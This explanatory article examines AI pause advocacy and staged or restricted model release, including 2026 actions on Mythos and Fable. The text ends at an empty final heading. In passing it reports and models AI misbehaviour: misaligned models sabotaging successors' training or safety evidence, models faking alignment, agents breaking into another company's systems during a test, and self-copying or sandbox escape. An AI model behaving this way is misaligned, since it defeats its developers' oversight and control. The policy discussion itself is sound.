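# Pause advocacy in AI safety and whether staged release meets its aims

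## Background: from training to public release

Pause advocates in the AI safety movement want companies and governments to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI models. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep much more capable models under control. In 2026, AI companies and the US government instead limited who could use certain new models, and when, while the companies went on training the next ones. Staged release means opening access in steps like this, starting with a few users or a weaker version and later extending to everyone or the full version.

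Both a pause and staged release concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model normally goes through a training run, testing, internal deployment (use by the company that built it), limited release to selected outsiders, and finally public release, though these steps often overlap. Restrictions on release apply to the last two steps, while pause advocates mostly talk about training. People disagree about whether restricting release can serve aims that concern training, and the answer depends largely on what happens inside the company before any outsider has access.

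### The training run

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. In pretraining, the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text and other data. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. At this stage only the company's engineers can use the model, and they mostly save snapshots of it and test them.

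Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 16,000 years to do this, so companies run huge numbers of chips in parallel.

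More compute lets a company train a larger model on more data, or give it more practice at tasks, and so far this has consistently improved performance. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as companies used more chips at once, bought better ones and trained for longer. Of these three sources of growth, longer training is the closest to its limit. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

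Better algorithms raise capability by getting more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the gain both as the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability and as the rise in capability on a fixed compute budget. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the compute needed drops threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Threefold may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly drop at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

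Gains in compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a year in which both triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". The two are not fully independent, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data, both of which pay off mainly at large scale. That finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it holds, a limit on compute would also hold back some of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

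Rules on training often use a compute threshold because a company can estimate how much compute a run will use before it begins, but learns the model's capability only later. Such a threshold becomes less effective as algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same model will take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and if it falls sixtyfold each year, less than 3 × 10²². *The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters nobody monitors.

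An effective rule at this step would prevent a new capability from being developed, so neither outsiders nor the developer would have it. It would not affect existing models or the harm people can already do with them.

### Testing and internal deployment

During and after training, the company's evaluators and some invited outsiders, including government bodies, test what the model can do and how it behaves. Requiring a model to pass tests before the next step can hold back a model with a known fault, but it can't catch faults the tests miss. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the behaviour of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before putting it into wide internal use in February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored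 internal use.

After that, the company's own staff start using the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work, often with fewer restrictions than customers get. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

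A rule on internal deployment could delay that work or attach conditions to it. OpenAI set itself such a rule for GPT-6 Astra, which it released to the public in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. The rule would not stop the training run that produced the model, and outsiders would have trouble checking compliance. Customers, journalists and researchers notice what a public model does. Internal use produces no such evidence, Kwon and Casper argue, so regulators depend on what companies choose or are obliged to disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. By contrast, a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provided for enforcement only once a company released a system externally.

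### Automated AI research

The internal use that matters most for the pace of development is automated AI research, in which AI models help build better ones by writing code, running experiments, analysing results and proposing changes to the training method. The improved method produces a stronger model, which the company uses for the same tasks, so the next improvement may come sooner. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. A company's use of its best model affects which models exist a year later, even if nobody outside the company can use the current one.

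Anthropic has tried to define when this would become dramatic. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second way to cross the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation, with signs of further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so with the ninefold yearly scaleup from the earlier example, one year would bring an effective scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

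It is hard to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two to four times as productive, but notes that the original reports advise a great deal of caution. Higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments still need chips and time. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress would probably lag behind the measures it had published. It also said that people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems.

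A more basic doubt is whether automated researchers would have enough compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews past advances, with some small-scale tests, and finds that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Many automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might therefore have more ideas than they could test. This is a reason to expect a slower loop, but not to think that the loop needs customers, since a company can run every step on a model that no outsider has used.

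### Limited and public release

In a limited release, selected customers or partners get access, often for a stated purpose. They usually reach the model through the company's servers. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) notes that hosted access lets the provider restrict and monitor use, because users don't receive the model itself. A rule at this step determines who gets access and on what terms. It can give defenders of computer systems a head start over attackers, but the developer still has the model.

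Public release means either opening the model to anyone who signs up or pays, or putting the weights online for download. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model or close an account, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. A rule against public release keeps the model from the general public for as long as the rule lasts and the weights stay secure. Training, internal use and any access already given to partners can continue during that time.

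Companies also split one model between the two steps, so the public can use the model but not all of its capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use with tasks in high-risk fields blocked, and as Claude Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

### Misuse and misalignment

How much a release rule achieves depends on which danger it is meant to address. Misuse means using a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Most potential misusers are outside the company that developed the model, so withholding it denies them the opportunity unless someone steals the weights. An employee could still misuse an unrestricted internal version. Because of this risk, Anthropic recommends that, once research is largely automated, developers restrict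 what even their own chief executives can do with a model.

Misalignment is a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user or any outside user at all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes misuse from misalignment in the case of cyberattacks and states that harm from a model's own misaligned actions can arise during internal development as well as after release. Anthropic expects serious sabotage by a misaligned model to be most plausible, in the near term, inside the major AI companies. A model working there might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence its developer uses to judge their safety. Restricting release limits the number of places where a misaligned model can act, but the model can still run inside the company that developed it, where Anthropic sees the most immediate opportunity for sabotage.

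### Halting development and halting deployment

A pause is a halt to training or developing models above some threshold of capability or compute, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. A slowdown, which companies also call "pacing", is a deliberate reduction in speed short of a halt. A release restriction limits who may use a finished model. OpenAI did a small version of each with Astra in 2026. It paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. It then slowed down, continuing smaller work under stricter controls while holding back some larger reinforcement learning runs. When the model was ready for release, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Most pause advocates want something much larger than a two-week pause at one company.

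Companies' written safety policies make the same distinction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A company holds back deployment because broad access to a dangerous model without adequate safeguards invites misuse. It halts development because thieves could take poorly protected weights, or because some faults, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' aims, may be possible to detect and correct only during training. The policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, requires it to restrict deployment if safeguards on use fall short, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if security falls short. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its "High" capability level, and during development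 too for one at "Critical", the level Astra reached in cybersecurity.

The count of eight makes the policies look somewhat stronger than they are. NVIDIA's entry only mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and METR quotes the same Google DeepMind passage under both headings. Anthropic's entry is out of date. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's older policy committed it to pause both development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals have contained their own risks. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set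 the pace.

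## What advocates of a pause or slowdown ask for

Pause advocates mostly want a restriction that would bind every leading developer at once, whereas Anthropic's worry about stopping alone applies to a pause at a single company. Advocates disagree about how much to restrict, how long the restriction should last and who should decide when it ends. By mid-2026, leaders and staff of several AI companies had asked for the means to slow down later, without asking anyone to slow down yet.

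### Six months or indefinitely

Pausing became a public issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that 31,810 people have signed. FLI, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the labs to stop voluntarily and in a way outsiders could verify, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

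The proposed pause was narrow. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI explained that other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market, such as GPT-4. It suggested using training compute as a stand-in for a system's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which very few companies could carry out.

FLI asked for a pause of at least six months but set no test for ending it. It wanted labs and outside experts to use the six months to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make compliant systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It did not say that training had to wait if the protocols were unfinished, but it did say that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks were manageable. It also admitted that the rest of its programme,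 including new regulators and tracking large pools of compute, would take longer than six months. Its main hope was that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate.

FLI responded to the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This argument is weaker for longer pauses, and most later proposals rely on an international agreement instead. When the six months ended in September 2023, FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories discussed what governments should do next.

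Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he thought FLI was worried about AI that competes with humans, when the real danger begins with AI that is smarter than humans. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing. Under anything like current conditions, he expected that building a smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, because nobody knows how to make it care about human life.

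Yudkowsky argued that six months was too short to solve the safety problem. The field of AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he thought a failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If he is right about both points, a six-month pause would allow almost no progress on the problem. Someone who expects useful safety methods within months, or expects early failures to be survivable, has much more reason to support FLI's six-month pause.

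Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute anyone may use for training and lower the cap over the years to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. He named no date or formal test for lifting the ban, but he wrote that surviving superhuman AI would take new scientific insights and probably a different kind of system, because nobody can read the inner workings of today's.

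An alliance of governments prepared to use force would make the decisions. Yudkowsky wanted the alliance to be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a GPU cluster built by a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. He explained in a later addendum that he meant conventional strikes and that the nuclear risk would come from retaliation. He thought a plan that needed every country's voluntary consent would not work, and he didn't expect governments to adopt his own. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines a draft treaty along similar lines, with compute thresholds for monitoring and prohibiting training.

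### An international agency with a veto

PauseAI, an activist organisation founded in 2023, wants a pause until people know how to build the most powerful systems safely. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has worked in more than 15 countries on about $600,000 in total. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach.

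The group has revised its proposal several times. In the version of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) changed this to "the most powerful general AI systems" and gave three criteria, any one of which is enough:

- more than 10¹² parameters, another word for weights
- more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute
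- an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

The compute criterion is low by 2026 standards. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, frontier training compute increases that much in about two and a half years, so the rule would now also cover models well behind the frontier. The test-score criterion would cover a model that a company trained with less compute by using better algorithms, if developers expected it to perform well. But it requires a forecast before training starts, and companies would have an interest in forecasting low scores.

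PauseAI would let training above these limits resume only if developers can guarantee safety. It accepts that this may never happen, and writes that nobody should ever train such systems if controlling them proves impossible. A new international agency would decide whether training could resume. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Training runs above a much smaller size, for example one billion parameters, would need the agency's approval, and the agency would verify that nobody was running forbidden ones. Its inspectors could track chips, monitor energy use, visit data centres and rely on whistleblowers.

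A treaty would set all this up. In 2024 PauseAI wanted every UN member state to sign it. In its 2025 version, PauseAI still seeks broad support, but it centres the treaty on the United States and China and asks for a fast process that no single country can block. It also urges individual countries to begin now, above all the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. It does not expect any country to hold back for long while its rivals continue, so a national pause would be only a first step.

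In its April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) asks for more than a technical breakthrough in safety before a superhuman system is deployed. Even if the agency had established that the system was safe, a large enough coalition of countries could still veto its deployment or object to the instructions and values its developers had given it.

PauseAI also plans for a time when training a dangerous model no longer takes a large data centre. It would limit the publication of more efficient training methods and restrict further improvements in computing hardware, on the grounds that chip tracking works only as long as dangerous training needs a lot of chips. These restrictions are much more intrusive than a cap on a few companies' training runs, and they would affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

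Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing a catastrophe. They would switch to a better method if someone found one, but they think a movement needs a single clear demand. They also think public pressure alone won't produce a treaty. That would also take agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and an organisation able to act quickly when an event suddenly makes a pause possible. PauseAI leaves most of the expert and technical work to others.

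### A ban on superintelligence and a global slowdown

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a different demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban has no fixed length and would stay in force until there was a broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

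The proposed ban on superintelligence is stricter than the 2023 letter because it replaces a six-month minimum with two conditions, and scientists alone could not lift it. It is also looser, because it does not restrict AI below superintelligence. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents the demand as an alternative to slowing AI development, with companies building controllable tools for health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

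The one-sentence Statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, or how to tell when a company has started developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky's point about thresholds applies here, since a company could train a series of slightly better models without any single run clearly breaking the ban. The Statement's brevity probably helped FLI attract an unusually wide range of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. FLI later listed more than 134,000 signatures.

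US legislators presented a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set up clear rules and model reviews (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*). Its definition of superintelligence is broader than FLI's because it includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Its conditions for ending the pause are also easier to recognise than a scientific consensus.

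Supporters of Team Human (*#TeamHuman*), a 2026 campaign fronted by YouTube creators, sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign wants governments to track and guard AI chips and to restrict how and when companies build new models. The United States, China and other major countries would agree on a "speed limit", and a watchdog like the IAEA would check compliance.

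Team Human gives no figure for this speed limit, no end date and no test for lifting it. It says the purpose is to give humanity time to work out how to stay in control. Without a figure, it is unclear whether governments would limit the yearly growth in training compute, the growth in measured capability, or just the number of new models that reach the public. The last might not slow development at all. Team Human's emphasis on how companies build models suggests it means one of the first two. It also endorses the demand to ban superintelligence for now, which goes further than the statement its supporters sign.

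### Asking for the option to slow down

People in the industry usually hold that a slowdown may become necessary but that nobody yet has a way to carry one out. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out this position at length in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Their concern is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

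Favaro and Clark consider three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think unlikely. AI might do most of the research while people still choose its direction and judge the results. Or AI might take over the research completely. Then the occasional misalignment of today's models could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. They would therefore like the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research have time to catch up.

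Anthropic expects it would pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Checking is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. One lab could pause at once, but Favaro and Clark think this would mainly change who is in front. They say a credible pause also needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and they leave all three open.

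The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has suggested a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* Under the treaty, a pause would begin once AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable. Countries could sign it without agreeing that the danger had already arrived, but they would still have to trust the institutes to warn them in time.

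Anthropic's position drew criticism because it commits the company to nothing until someone builds a verification system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, accused Anthropic of promoting an option it did not plan to take, with its expected stock market listing in mind. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, mocked the company for warning about the end of humanity and then racing ahead. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. Marcus's charge is hard to test for now. If verification worked and rivals agreed to stop, Anthropic would have to stop too or break its word.

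A month later, employees of AI companies made a similar request to the US government. *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. The signatories warn that automated research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

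The signatories describe their proposal as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. They also want measures that address the pace of research inside the companies. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, a distinction that some news coverage missed, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Some signatories want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter's wording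 let all of them sign because it separates preparing to intervene from intervening. The letter had strong support among senior researchers, but a rough count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter gave up too much for this breadth. In his view, a phrase like "emerging risks" lets readers think of today's security incidents while signatories think of human extinction. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help much once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was soft but thought a blunter one would have lost important signatures. They disagree mostly about tactics, since both want people to take the danger much more seriously. But their disagreement matters for what the letter can achieve,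 because a government could build the tools and never use them.

### Controls on release

Some of the same advocates also want to restrict the release of finished models. The agency PauseAI proposes would approve deployments as well as training runs. Before approving a deployment, it would test the model and have independent experts attack it to find faults (red-teaming). It would allow deployment only if the model had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI warns against relying entirely on such tests, which is one reason it also wants controls on training.

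In June 2026, after the White House set up a voluntary framework for frontier AI, Anthony Aguirre called for a mandatory government review of the most powerful systems before release in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). Under his proposal, the government could block any system that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. His example, which mainly concerns misuse, was Anthropic's Mythos, a system that can find software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades.

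The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for limits on development as well as this review. Its *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*, written for the US government, called for a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves. In September 2026, FLI urged people to press AI companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. This demand is unusual because it directly targets internal use.

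ControlAI, another advocacy group, would combine these controls in one licensing system. A national regulator would license frontier developers and check that their models were safe before, during and after development. It would also prohibit capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission, break out of its computing environment or improve itself autonomously. A developer could lose its permission to continue well before it had anything to release.

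### Public support

Advocates often cite polls to show that the public is on their side. Hardin reports a US poll by FLI in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. PauseAI puts US support for a pause at 64% to 69%, a range it has repeated since at least October 2024. Team Human cites a September 2026 poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

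The polls produced similar results but asked different questions. Someone may want to postpone superintelligence and still be happy for companies to train better models next year, so FLI's 64% does not measure support for a pause on all frontier training. Max Tegmark of FLI went even further beyond what the poll measured when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure measures only how many people like the current lack of regulation. Advocacy groups also chose which of these polls to publicise, and all the polls asked about policies whose downsides respondents did not have to bear.

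Da Rui and Fournes accept that favourable opinion is not enough. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support. They conclude that politicians respond to voters who organise and will remember the issue at an election, and feel almost no pressure from private concern alone.

### Five aims and the steps they concern

Advocates and companies give several reasons for wanting a pause or slowdown, and sometimes for wanting release controls as well. Five aims recur in their texts:

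- Stop growth in the strongest models. PauseAI's proposal states this most directly, and Yudkowsky's article in TIME takes it furthest.
- Gain time for safety research. Favaro and Clark give this reason in *When AI builds itself*, and FLI's 2023 letter set aside six months for writing safety protocols.
- Bring decisions under public control. FLI objected in the 2023 letter to leaving them to "unelected tech leaders", and its 2025 Statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban.
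- End the race between companies and between countries. Team Human wants the United States and China to slow down together for this reason.
- Reduce harm from models in use. PauseAI's rule on deployment and FLI's June 2026 call for review before release both serve this aim.

A measure may serve one aim but not another. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they would gain time and ease the race, but the public would have no more say. Government review of every release would give the public some control over which models people can use, but the companies could keep racing to train stronger ones. The table shows when in a model's life cycle each demand would take effect.

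| Demand | Step it binds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's 2023 letter | Training runs for models more powerful than GPT-4 | Models already on the market and other AI research |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | Large training runs, and the GPU clusters that carry them out | Small training runs under a falling compute cap |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training and deployment | Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in images |
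| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence, including training | All development short of superintelligence |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Development of advanced AI, and both development and deployment of superintelligence | Advanced AI that follows the new rules, once the regulator is running |
| Team Human's slowdown | Supply of chips and the building of new models | Development within an unspecified speed limit |
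| Anthropic's option to pause | Frontier development, if rivals verifiably stop too | Everything until such an agreement exists |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No step yet; the tools would apply to automated AI research inside companies | Everything until governments decide to use the tools |
| FLI's mandatory review | Release | Training and internal deployment |
| FLI's limit on self-improvement | Internal deployment for AI research | Other uses of existing models |
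| ControlAI's licences | Every step from before development to after it | Development that meets the licence conditions |

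## How staged and restricted releases have worked

AI companies have voluntarily held back models since at least 2019, and in 2026 the US government began asking or ordering them to do so. Nearly all of these limits applied only to customers and the public. The exception was a June 2026 directive that also covered some of the developer's own employees.

### GPT-2 and the changing meaning of staged release

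In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It had trained the model in four sizes and published the weights one size at a time. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August, and the full 1.5 billion version in November, about nine months after the first.

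OpenAI meant to use the months between releases to look for problems, so that it could fix them or change its plans for the next size. In May it also published samples of text from all four sizes. Before anyone could download the larger models, researchers could use these samples to study the models' biases and to train people and software to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI chose the schedule itself and had the full model throughout. The schedule did not limit training or OpenAI's own use.

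People now use the term "staged release" more loosely. Most frontier models run on their developers' servers, and developers rarely publish the weights of progressively larger versions of a model. A developer typically starts with a small group of users, fixes the problems they find, and then admits more people. It may also hold back some functions at first, such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. In 2026 the US government began helping to choose the first users.

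### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to find and repair the flaws first.

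Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Participants could scan their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and carry out simulated attacks. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. Anthropic's own staff also kept access.

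No US law required any of this. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that large developers in California must assess catastrophic risks and review their precautions when they decide whether to deploy a model. They may still release a model despite such risks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. CMS found the EU's rules stricter but thought it unclear whether they applied to Mythos. CMS also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that support Anthropic's description of the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next-best model.

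Anthropic set no end date for the restricted release. It first wanted to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs and test them on a less risky model. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Many of these organisations worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

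A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, while Mythos Preview stayed restricted. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic considered Fable 5's capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. The public therefore got a comparable model, with the riskiest uses blocked, nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

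### The White House request on Mythos

In April Anthropic was already planning to add about 70 companies to the first 50 or so. Around the end of the month the White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried that the model's cyber capabilities might get into the wrong hands and that Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve both the government and more customers (Transformer, *Government control of AI has begun*). In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" and added that talks about admitting more organisations were continuing.

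The White House had no specific legal authority to block a deployment. Transformer points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but would have risked worsening an already poor relationship with the administration. The request concerned new customers and did not apply to training or Anthropic's internal use. Existing partners kept their access, and staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, were testing the model.

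The hold lasted about a month. Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, admitting roughly twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not mention the request or explain what had changed.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. Until then, the government had tested frontier models under agreements with individual companies. The most recent, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, came in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the order, several agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a common procedure.

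The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives national security as the reason for the review. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early.

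The order's government review of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, through both the review and the period when only the partners have access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

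Taking part is voluntary. The order gives the government no power to stop a release and states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also does not limit training or internal deployment. The agencies had barely started on the procedure when the government intervened in two releases that June.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

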